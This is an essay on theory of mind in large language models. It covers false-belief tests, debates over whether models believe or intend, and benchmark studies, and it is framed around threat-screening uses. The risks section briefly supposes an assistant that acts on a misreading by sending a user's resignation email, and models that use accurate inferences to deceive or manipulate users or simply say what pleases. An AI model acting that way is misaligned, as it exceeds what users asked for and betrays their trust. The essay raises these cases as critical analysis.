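# Theory of mind in large language models and its use where errors may be irreversible

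## What theory of mind is and how a language model is tested for it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to people, and to use them to explain or predict what those people do. People use it constantly, mostly without noticing, for instance when they decide how to take a message. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting online with classmates, who had teased her about her tanned complexion and called her "Mexican", though she is not. When a friend asked what she was doing on Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." According to the Associated Press' *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*, the message triggered her school's surveillance software, and she was arrested before the morning was over. Her mother says that the girl was interrogated and strip-searched, and spent the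 night in a jail cell.

The words alone do not show whether this was a threat. A reader has to work out whether the girl wanted to get a laugh or to kill people, how she thought her friends would take the sentence, and whether she had any plan for Thursday. The teasing is good evidence here because it gives an ordinary reason for a bitter joke. Her mother called the comments "wrong" and "stupid" but thought the context showed that they were no threat. Someone who sees only the sentence lacks that context and may have little freedom to wait for it. Fortune (2025) reports that a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to law enforcement immediately.

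The term comes from *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, in which the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) called the inference of mental states a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them can help predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas. At the end of each tape, the trainer froze the picture, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not give the answer away. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to take cement blocks out of a box.

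Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them, but they admitted that this first experiment could not rule out other explanations. Sarah might have completed a familiar sequence of events out of habit, or picked whatever she would have done in the actor's place. People now argue in much the same way about whether language models are only completing familiar text. Premack and Woodruff asked only whether the chimpanzee made inferences, and left aside how accurate they were because that question was too difficult for the time being. That was a sensible place to begin with a chimpanzee, but anyone who has to decide what to do about the girl in Tennessee needs to know how accurate a model's inferences are.

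### The false-belief task

Correctly predicting what someone will do is weak evidence of theory of mind, because the facts of the situation are often enough to make the prediction. Bloom and German (2000), taking up a point made by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describe a person who knows there is chocolate in a basket and watches somebody else search for food. She may expect him to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there. But if he wrongly believes the chocolate is somewhere else, she has to consider his belief to predict correctly where he will look.

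In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested whether children understand that someone else can hold a false belief. In the best-known version of their story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is away. Children are asked where Maxi will look for it, and the correct answer is the cupboard. According to the study's abstract, which appears in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the 3–4-year-olds, 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds answered correctly for both of two such stories. Forgetting explains little of this, since only about a fifth of the 4–6-year-olds' errors came with a failure to remember the first location. Wimmer and Perner then continued the story so that the character wanted either to mislead a rival or to help a friend find the object. Of the children who had correctly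 identified his belief, 85% also understood that he would unintentionally send the rival to the object's actual location and the friend to the old one.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children worldwide go from answering such questions consistently wrong to answering them consistently correctly, typically in the preschool years, so younger children are not merely guessing.

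The version that most people know is the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985. It runs as follows:

1. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell which is which (the naming question).
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk.
3. While she is away, Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in her own box.
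4. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the belief question: "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The correct answer is the basket.
5. The experimenter asks where the marble really is (the reality question) and where it was at the beginning (the memory question).

The naming, reality and memory questions are controls. They help rule out that a child failed the belief question only because she mixed up the dolls, missed the move or forgot the start. If she answers the controls correctly and still says that Sally will look in the box, she has probably not separated what Sally knows from what she herself knows. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 children without a diagnosis passed the belief question, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome and 4 of 20 autistic children.

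### From a children's test to a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to answer questions and act as an assistant. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each possible next piece. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

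To test such a system, researchers replace the dolls with a written story, add the question, and submit both as a prompt, the text the model responds to. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, ran each test on each model in 15 separate chats. The models carried nothing over between chats, so each chat could count as a new participant, although the variation among one model's chats reflects randomness in how the model generates answers rather than differences between individuals. For comparison, 250 people recruited online read the same items and typed their answers. Five coders then scored the answers with the protocols that psychologists use for human participants. When two coders scored the same answer, they agreed more than 95% of the time.

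A language model's training text may include the published tests, which is not a concern when testing four-year-olds. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new items with the same logic but different names, places and objects. They considered this a limited safeguard for false-belief and faux pas stories, whose structure is so regular that a model could exploit it even when the wording changes. They also included control stories in which the second character moves a different object. A respondent that always names the last place mentioned will get both versions wrong, so the controls help distinguish that habit from a failure to follow the character's belief.

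Free-text answers take people a long time to score. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) instead uses more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of task. The prompt tells the model to read a scenario and return only the letter of its chosen option, with no explanation. The researchers set the randomness to zero, asked each question five times with the options in a different order because models can favour a position in the list, and averaged the results. This method makes it practical to test 22 models, but a model cannot express doubt unless one of the options happens to allow it. Because the prompt forbids written reasoning, the results also give little evidence of how a reasoning model would do if it could work through the story first.

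The main kinds of item in such tests are these:

| Kind of item | What the respondent has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-order belief | What someone takes to be the case | Where will Sally look for her marble? |
| Higher-order belief | What someone thinks about another person's thoughts | Does Mary know that John thinks he will win? |
| Faux pas | That a speaker gave offence without knowing some important fact | Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them |
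| Irony | That a speaker means something other than the words, usually the opposite | "Lovely weather", said in a downpour |
| Intention | What someone is trying to achieve, sometimes through a hint | A friend remarks on the heat to someone standing by a closed window |
| Emotion | What someone feels, including when one event affects two people differently | One colleague gets the promotion that another had long hoped for |

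Higher-order items can keep adding layers, though people soon lose track. Premack and Woodruff wrote that people become uncomfortable at about four layers. Most items test a single ability, but understanding the message from Tennessee requires several at once, because a joke of that kind works only if its author believes her friends know she does not mean it.

The scoring rules matter as much as the stories. In the faux pas test, the key question is whether the speaker knew the awkward fact (did Lisa know that the curtains were new?), and the correct answer is always no, so a model biased towards attributing ignorance would get full marks. Strachan and colleagues therefore added stories in which the speaker's remark suggests that she did know. Their main scoring also counted it as wrong to reply that the story leaves the matter unclear. That is defensible for a story written to imply an answer.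 But with a real message, "I can't tell from this" may be the best reply, and a test that marks it wrong rewards a model for giving a definite answer.

The correct answer about Sally's marble follows from the story, but the answers to many other items depend on what competent readers agree on. Tong and colleagues had two trained annotators independently answer nearly all of their questions. The two agreed on every question in a task about people who like different foods, about 77% in a task on predicting actions, and about 72% in one on second-order false beliefs. GPT-5.1, one of the models under test, had generated most of the stories and proposed answers to the questions. Where the annotators departed from those answers or flagged a flaw, another expert revised or discarded the item. This is a reasonable way to check a benchmark, but it tends to remove the cases most like the girl's message,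 where sensible people disagree and the fact of interest is what the author intended, regardless of what her readers agree on.

### Proposed uses

Several groups want machines that can make such inferences. Street (2024) gives several examples of their use in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*. A user who types "Help me file my tax return" may want an adviser, help with the form or a lesson in how taxes work. An assistant that can tell which will serve the user better. A teaching system could fit an explanation to what the learner already knows. Chatbots for elderly care or psychological support could respond to how a person feels, and an assistant in a negotiation could judge when to raise a contentious point. Street also suggests that a model able to recognise a malicious purpose could withhold dangerous information, such as which compounds produce a particular chemical.

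The first risk Street lists is that the model misreads the user. For example, a user complains about the boss, and the assistant assumes the user wants to quit and sends a resignation email, when the user only wanted a new project clarified. Acting on a correct reading can also be a mistake, because moods and wishes pass. She also notes that people are more likely to judge an act intentional when they disapprove of its outcome. A model that has picked up this tendency would see malice too readily, which would be a problem in a system that screens messages for threats.

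Other risks grow as the inferences improve. A system that accurately infers what someone believes and wants can more easily deceive that person or sell them something, and a user who feels understood may disclose too much or come to depend on the system. If only some people have access to a negotiating agent that is very good at such inferences, the rest are at a disadvantage. The case for building this ability therefore depends heavily on who uses it and for what.

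In security work the benefits and harms often fall on different people. Educators told reporters that school monitoring has saved lives, according to Fortune, while Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that it has "routinized law enforcement access and presence in students' lives". Military planners also use the psychologists' term. *Theory of Mind*, a notice from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme to develop "an algorithmic theory of mind" that would model how adversaries see their situation and predict what they will do, so that officials can choose better ways to deter or induce particular actions. The solicitation for the programme, called Kallisti, followed in 2025. It covers an adversary's view of risk and reward and pairs algorithms with human experts, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*. DARPA's stated goal is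 algorithms in general, and a language model would be only one way to supply them.

A model that misunderstands a tax question can try again. But if it mistakes a suicidal person's message for a joke, or an adversary's military exercise for the start of an attack, someone may die before anyone notices the error.

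## What it means to say that a model understands, believes or intends

Suppose a man types to a chatbot, "If my brother takes my car again, I'll kill him." The company running the chatbot uses the model to check conversations for danger, and for this one the model outputs, "He does not mean it." We could say that the model has worked out what the man intends, which credits it with an ability to infer other people's mental states, or that it believes the man is harmless, which credits it with a mental state of its own.

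Having mental states and being able to infer those of others are separate abilities, and a model could have either without the other, though people often treat the two claims as one. Three-year-olds have beliefs and desires but fail the false-belief task. A paper questionnaire with a scoring key can help identify people who are depressed, though it has no beliefs. So someone who is sure that models have no beliefs still has to find out how well models infer what people think and feel.

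Neither claim implies that the model is conscious. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is first-person experience, such as what it is like to have a toothache. Access consciousness is only the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once, which an outsider could describe completely. Masley holds that a machine could have access consciousness without any experience, and that thinking mostly depends on neither. Some philosophers hold that representation itself depends on experience, but they would have to argue for that extra premise separately.

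A model that could report its own internal states perfectly might still misjudge what a person believes or intends, because these are different abilities. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes how Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, injected "thoughts" into models' neural networks and found that the models could at least sometimes detect and describe them.

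### Prediction as the test of belief

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compared three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was built to do, so one can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will use those beliefs to pursue what it wants.

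Dennett wrote that anything is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if this strategy reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour. He thought belief was perfectly objective, but that only someone using the strategy could detect it. He did not require consciousness. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as writing that some computers qualify as intentional systems "whether or not any computer can be conscious".

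This looks far too generous, since Dennett himself noted that the strategy works on thermostats, which turn off the boiler when they "believe" the room is warm enough, and even on lightning, which "wants" the best path to the ground. A natural reply is that attributing beliefs to a thermostat yields hardly any predictions, and its design yields the same ones. The stance is more useful with a chess program, because a player who knows nothing about the program's code can still predict that it will leave a knight alone if taking it would lose a rook.

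*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's approach but explains why it can be harder to apply to a language model than to a person or an animal. A change of context can easily change a model's apparent beliefs, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a way to measure how serious this is. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about what to do. They then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16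 answers and represented the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where α and β depend on the question and *z* depends on the case. Because β is positive, a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. If a model has nothing that works like a belief, no single number per case should be able to reproduce its answers.

Smolin and Wilder inferred the single number *z* from the answers to one type of question and used it to predict the answers to the others. For the most capable models, the predictions scored 0.8 to 0.95 for ranking the answers correctly, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They stayed accurate for fields and types of wording not used to fit the formula. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose answers also changed more with framing. Acting whenever the probability exceeds one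 third, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and accepting a bet at 2:1 are all the same rule, but weaker models often required a higher probability before betting.

So attributing beliefs to a strong model helps to predict its behavior, but this does not show that those beliefs are correct. A model that consistently mistook serious threats for jokes could do very well on this test. The test also did not involve reading real people's intentions. Werewolf comes closest, but the players in those games were language models.

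### Beliefs as internal states

For philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, successful prediction from the outside is not enough. To believe that the man is harmless, a system must have an internal state that represents him as harmless and that plays the right part in producing its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collected five conditions that different theories place on such representations:

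- They carry information about the thing they represent.
- They causally affect what the system does.
- They interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They arose through some process of selection, such as evolution or, arguably, training.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from research on models' internal activity that language models meet all five. They are much less sure that models have beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to guide action together with desires, and a system might represent the world in detail yet behave too haphazardly for its representations to count as beliefs. They consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, because if a slight rewording changes what a model does, it is hard to say what its internal states are guiding it towards.

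They offer two replies. One is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so the one playing chess today need not share any goals with the one that wrote poetry yesterday. The other is that the model may have one stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and its statements vary because they do not always match its beliefs.

There is some evidence for separate agents. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in the answers to a given case. But both replies create a problem for the company with the chatbot. If each conversation has its own agent, a good record with earlier users is weaker evidence about the agent judging this man. And if the underlying goal is to please, the answer "He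 does not mean it" may only reflect what the company hoped to hear.

Philosophers also disagree about how closely an internal state must resemble a human one to count as a belief or desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories allow language agents (programs built around a language model) to have beliefs and desires. It concedes that psychofunctionalists, for whom the internal workings of a human mind matter, may deny this because a machine's workings are so different. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no fact about whether "belief" applies to them.

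### The chatbot as a performer

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes that a chatbot plays a character. The conversation begins with hidden text that describes the character, such as a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues the text with what that character would plausibly say. On this view, the character can have beliefs in the way that Hamlet does, but the model has none.

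Shanahan and colleagues' best argument uses the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can play without picking one, as long as its answers are consistent with each other. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. They think the same is true of the character the chatbot plays. At any point many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some out.

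The same method helps to distinguish between kinds of false statement. If the company regenerates the verdict on the man 20 times and gets 20 different stories, the model is probably making things up. If the verdict hardly changes, the model may be like one trained before the 2022 football World Cup that consistently gives the outdated answer that France are the champions. Consistency would rule out invention, but the man could still be dangerous.

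One objection is that once a system can send emails or move money, it makes little difference whether it acts or only plays at acting. Shanahan and colleagues concede this, and observe that someone tricked into sending real money would take little comfort in learning that the trickster was playing a role. They also say that their account describes models before the further training that turns them into commercial products, and that it is unclear how this training affects the account. The argument from 20 questions is also weaker for reasoning models. Shanahan and colleagues note in a footnote that a chatbot could easily write down its object in a hidden monologue, and reasoning models do write before they answer.

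The metaphor remains useful because it suggests where a model's behaviour might change, for instance when a long conversation leads the assistant to play a rejected lover. But people can also use it to excuse too much. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) reads Shanahan and colleagues as allowing people to say that a chatbot is in pain if they mean only within the fiction. One could likewise say that the assistant believes something about the man only within the fiction. The man and his brother are real, however, and the company has to decide what to do about them.

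### The charge of anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that lacks them. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the intentional stance misleads people into anthropomorphizing language models, which it says contain no beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence.

The sceptics' most persuasive point is about how people react to conversation. According to Macrine (2026), throughout human evolution only living bodies that had to keep themselves alive could hold a fluent, responsive conversation, so people take such conversation as a sign of a mind even when they know they are talking to software. Macrine's hypothesis implies that a system's human-like signals will determine how people respond, whatever they believe about the system, so changing the interface should help more than educating users. If the hypothesis is right, a moderator's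 strong impression that the model understands the man is very weak evidence that it does, though the impression could still be correct.

Other sceptics grant that a model's words mean something. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that a model could work like a printing press, so that even its new sentences get their meaning from human writing. They then question how such a device could refer to anything new. The man with the car is presumably new to everyone who wrote the training text, although a defender could answer that the man's own messages supply the reference. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that a model's words could be meaningful without the model intending anything by them, and finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality or agency. On this view, "He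 does not mean it" could be meaningful and true without the model believing it.

Two common sceptical arguments are weaker. One is that models only learn to predict text, to which Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict text about it. The other is that a model has no contact with the things it describes. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a barometer reading can represent a coming storm even though the storm did not cause it, because falling air pressure causes both. Text about angry brothers could be connected to angry brothers in a similarly indirect way.

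Masley complains that people who say a model cannot "really" think usually go on to infer that it will fail in any situation it has not seen before. He thinks human terms can mislead by making a system seem more capable than it is, but that avoiding them can also mislead by making it seem less capable. Nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts things. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept that all their predictions succeed and still deny that the models have beliefs. That position is consistent, but it leaves the sceptic with no reason to expect the model to fail with the man in particular.

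### Matching the answer or matching the method

There is a similar disagreement about the claim that a model can infer other people's mental states, as distinct from having its own. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind largely because they mean different things by it. Some ask whether a model that reads about someone's actions attributes the same mental states to them as people do (behaviour-matching). Others ask whether it infers those states by the same computation as people do (computation-matching). A still stricter version requires the computation to work like a theory, inferring beliefs and desires by working backwards from actions through a model of how beliefs and desires produce them.

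Hu and colleagues compare this to multiplication. A machine that looks up every product in a stored table gives the same answers as someone who knows how to multiply, except when a pair of numbers is missing from the table. They also imagine an engineer who learns that children show self-recognition by seeing a red dot on their forehead in a mirror and touching it. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the test, but this does not mean it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

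Suppose that a model answers 95 of 100 false-belief stories as adults do. A researcher interested in behaviour would take this as strong evidence of theory of mind, but one interested in computation would consider it weak evidence, because we would expect the same score from a model that had learned the pattern of such stories. The second researcher changes a detail that people would presumably handle easily, sees the model fail, and concludes that it never had the ability. Hu and colleagues find this disagreement in the literature and point out that both conclusions can be right.

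Hu and colleagues favour studying the computation, but this is difficult, partly because psychologists have not settled how people infer mental states. People may reason from a theory, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go straight from visible cues to a mental state. Altered stories also test other things, such as whether the model knows what "transparent" implies, and people do worse on some of these stories too. For scientific purposes, Hu and colleagues want tests that isolate the ability. Where a product could cause emotional or physical harm, they accept that a developer might demand success however complicated the situation.

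The company has no particular reason to copy the human method, since people misread threats too. A nonhuman method that made fewer mistakes would be better. But the company cannot accept something like the lookup table, because it has no list of everything angry men might say.

### The man outside his brother's house

Two nights later the man writes that he has parked outside his brother's house and repeats the remark about killing him. This time the company asks the model whether to call the police. How the company interprets the first verdict, and so what it would expect now, depends on which position it accepts.

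| Position | What "He does not mean it" commits one to | What to expect now |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | The model's answers and choices fit those of a rational agent that thinks the man harmless | It takes the new fact into account, and its advice fits its revised opinion |
| Representational view | An internal state represented the man as harmless and helped to produce the verdict | The same, provided that such states also guide its advice; otherwise opinion and advice may come apart |
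| Role-play | The character of a careful assistant thinks him harmless | Whatever that character would do, unless the conversation has pulled the model into another role |
| Scepticism | The sentence is a plausible continuation of the text, and nobody has judged the man | Sensible advice if the training text contains many similar exchanges, with no assurance otherwise |
| Behaviour-matching | The model said what people would have said | Little, unless the tests included cases like this one |
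| Computation-matching | The model reached its verdict as people would | It copes with the new fact about as well as people do |

None of these positions implies that the man was harmless. To find that out, the company would have to compare many verdicts with what the people concerned intended or went on to do.

The choice of words still matters because it affects what the company thinks it can leave unchecked. If its staff say that the model understands the man, they will expect it to notice when a familiar joke has become alarming, though nobody has tested it on a man parked outside his brother's house. If they say only that it agreed with human reviewers on 95% of last year's messages, they have less reason to expect that. They could test which description is safer by keeping the man's wording and changing the facts, or by keeping the facts and changing the wording. They could also ask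 the model to decide what to do, since correctly stating what someone intends (literal theory of mind) does not guarantee acting well on it (functional theory of mind).

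## Tests with written stories

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, posted a paper arguing that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of their training. He had given them the kind of false-belief story that psychologists use with children, and thought the best model did about as well as a nine-year-old. The version he published in 2024 used a harder test and made a more modest claim, that GPT-4 solved about as many tasks as a six-year-old. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the 40 tasks from scratch so that models could not have memorised them.

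Half of the tasks have the same plot as the Sally-Anne test. In the other half, someone finds a closed container with the wrong label, and the model has to predict what that person thinks is inside. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which reuses the tasks, mentions an old worry that a respondent can get such stories right just by presuming that the main character will be mistaken. Kosinski therefore matched every false-belief story with three controls in which the character's belief is true, for instance because the label is correct, and then reversed all four. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight versions correctly. GPT-4 got credit for 75% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 for 20%.

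No children took these 40 tasks. Kosinski compared the models' scores with those of children in earlier studies that used similar stories. Although GPT-4's score matched that of six-year-olds, it may have made quite different mistakes.

### Altered stories

The first version of Kosinski's paper drew a reply within weeks. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of the stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and changed small details. Here is one of them, slightly shortened, beside its altered version:

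| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Story | A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam comes across the bag for the first time. She cannot see what is inside. She reads the label. | A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it. The plastic is transparent, so anyone can see the contents, but the label reads "chocolate". Sam comes across the bag for the first time. She reads the label. |
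| What Sam should believe is in the bag | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| Probability GPT-3.5 gave to her believing "chocolate" | 99% | 95% |

The popcorn and the label stay the same, and Sam still reads the label. Only what she can see is different. A reader will change the answer if they keep track of Sam's evidence, but not if they have only learned that people in such stories believe the label.

GPT-3.5 also predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate when she could not read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn (97%), and when she had packed the popcorn and written the label herself (87%). In Ullman's other story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 still predicted that John would be wrong about where the cat was when the containers were transparent, when the cat was on top of them instead of inside, and when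 Mark had phoned to tell him about the move. It even gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, though Mark had just taken it out.

Ullman first reported that in the transparent-bag story GPT-3.5 also got a second question wrong, about what Sam was delighted to have found. He later corrected this result because his prompt had contained an extra space before one sentence. Removing the extra space changed the model's most likely answer from chocolate to popcorn, although the spacing has no bearing on what Sam believes.

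Ullman argued that a model's failures should count for more than its average score. One telling failure can outweigh many right answers, as with a machine that multiplies by looking up products in a table. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces Kosinski's reply that Ullman had selected two of the 40 tasks and designed eight true-belief scenarios that GPT-3.5 failed. Eight chosen failures can't show how often a model fails, but Ullman was making a claim about what the model had learned, and a few clear failures are enough for that. The controls in Kosinski's 2024 version are a better answer, because a model that always predicted that the character was mistaken would have failed every task.

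Ullman assumed that his changes to the stories would not matter to people. Strachan and colleagues tested this with 757 participants, who failed on half of the altered stories. GPT models also did poorly, but some of the changes Ullman called "trivial" evidently mattered to people too.

### The faux pas result

Ullman had found a model failing where it seemed to have succeeded, and Strachan and colleagues found something like the reverse in their main study. They compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people on five tests. Including the follow-up experiments, 1,907 people took part. People and all three models were close to perfect on false belief, even with newly written stories. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories, in which a character says something untrue and the respondent has to explain why. But it scored well below people on faux pas. GPT-3.5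 got almost nothing right on that test, while LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest model, was perfect in all but one of its runs.

The GPT models recognised that Jill would be hurt when her friend Lisa called her new curtains horrible. But when asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 replied that this was unclear from the story. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker knew. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the model could not infer what the speaker knew, it could think of several possibilities but not rank them, or it had a best guess but would not commit to it. They then asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know. GPT-4 answered every item correctly without further prompting, which fits only the third explanation.

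To check for a bias towards attributing ignorance, they wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Amanda meets Michael, once an awkward boy who wrote poetry, at a school reunion. Depending on the ending, she tells him she hopes not to meet an awkward boy who wrote poetry, asks him where the bar is, or asks whether he still writes poetry. The first ending suggests that she has not recognised him, the second suggests nothing either way, and the third suggests that she has.

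GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction with the ending, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B treated the questions about the bar and about poetry much the same, so its perfect score on faux pas probably came from a habit of attributing ignorance. What set GPT-4 apart from people was how often it declined to choose:

| Ending | People who were unsure | GPT-4 responses that were unsure |
|---|---|---|
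| Suggests the speaker did not know | 11 of 303 | 6 of 90 |
| Suggests neither | 28 of 303 | 42 of 90 |
| Suggests the speaker knew | 0 of 298 | 17 of 90 |

This is good evidence because the results could have contradicted each explanation. The source of the caution is less clear. Strachan and colleagues suspect the training meant to stop GPT models from making things up, but OpenAI does not publish enough detail to check. A small change of wording raised GPT-4's score from well below human level to perfect. Someone who used it to screen messages could get very different results from asking "Did she mean it?" and "Is it more likely that she meant it or that she didn't?"

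### Results published in 2026

Developers have long since replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are among the newest models in the 2026 studies, and stronger ones have since come out, so current models may no longer have some of the weaknesses below.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, returned to the plain false-belief story, giving 192 passages to 41 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). In half of the passages, the main character is present when someone moves the object. For each passage, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two locations as the next word, so guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 56.4%, and only 14 of the 41 responded reliably to whether the character had been present. The best, versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, reached 74.5%. The 613 people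 who each completed one passage scored 82.7%.

These were mostly small models from older families such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, tested without letting them write out any reasoning. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. I don't expect the averages to hold for today's best models. The human score is more useful because it shows that people get about one in six of these passages wrong, so a perfect score is well above human level.

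de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, asked whether reasoning models withstand Ullman's changes. Newer models might have seen his stories in training, so they wrote a new one for each change. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, and then Claude again with its reasoning switched off. A correct answer with a correct explanation earned full marks, and a near miss earned half. The table sets averages of their scores beside Ullman's figures for GPT-3.5:

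| Change to the story | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong belief | Four reasoning models: share of marks | Claude without reasoning: share of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled container is transparent | 95% | 94% | 50% |
| The character cannot read | 98% | 81% | 75% |
| A trusted friend has revealed the contents | 97% | 94% | 100% |
| The character filled and labelled the container | 87% | 88% | 50% |
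| Someone moves the object between transparent containers | 94% | 13% | 0% |
| The object is on top of the containers, not inside | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| The person moving the object phones the character about it | 97% | 100% | 75% |

Reasoning models handled most of the changes but failed almost completely on two. Each change was tested with only one story and two questions, and there was no human comparison, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. The two near-zero rows, however, are hard to attribute to chance.

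de Haan and colleagues also reprint results from an existing benchmark of reworded Sally-Anne stories, and these contain a warning. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of those in which the character's belief was true. For GPT-4o, which does not reason first, it was the other way round, with 38.5% and 80.5%. When o3-mini put more effort into reasoning, its score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs and fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true ones. (The larger o1 did not get worse in this way.) A model with such a record would often think people mistaken when they are not.

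The better models do well on richer stories. In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues (2026) gave five models and a group of people an adapted version of the Strange Stories, varying the number of useful clues and adding distracting details. Older and smaller models did much worse when clues were few, but GPT-4o performed comparably to people even in the hardest conditions. In the study by de Haan and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks on the Strange Stories. Claude and Grok-3-mini misread one story, in which a boy cleaning the kitchen has just made a bag of flour explode when his father walks in and remarks on how clean everything is. Both models considered sarcasm but concluded that the father had not yet noticed the flour.

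CogToM, with 46 kinds of task, is the broadest of these benchmarks. Tong and colleagues found that Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80%. On tasks that earlier benchmarks covered, 90% to 100% of the models' answers to many questions were correct. But on questions about what another person can perceive, the median accuracy was about 20%, even though the two human annotators agreed completely. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on recognising hidden emotions, which children learn late, but 62% on judging whether someone knows something based on what they have seen, which children learn early.

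Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the models must have been making a systematic mistake about perception. The mistake may be narrow, because Tong and colleagues built one of their perspective-taking tasks by swapping new nouns into five templates, and a single misunderstanding could cause wrong answers on every question made from the same template. They also did not let the models write out their reasoning. Still, the result agrees with the two rows with poor scores in the table above, where the character only has to see the object.

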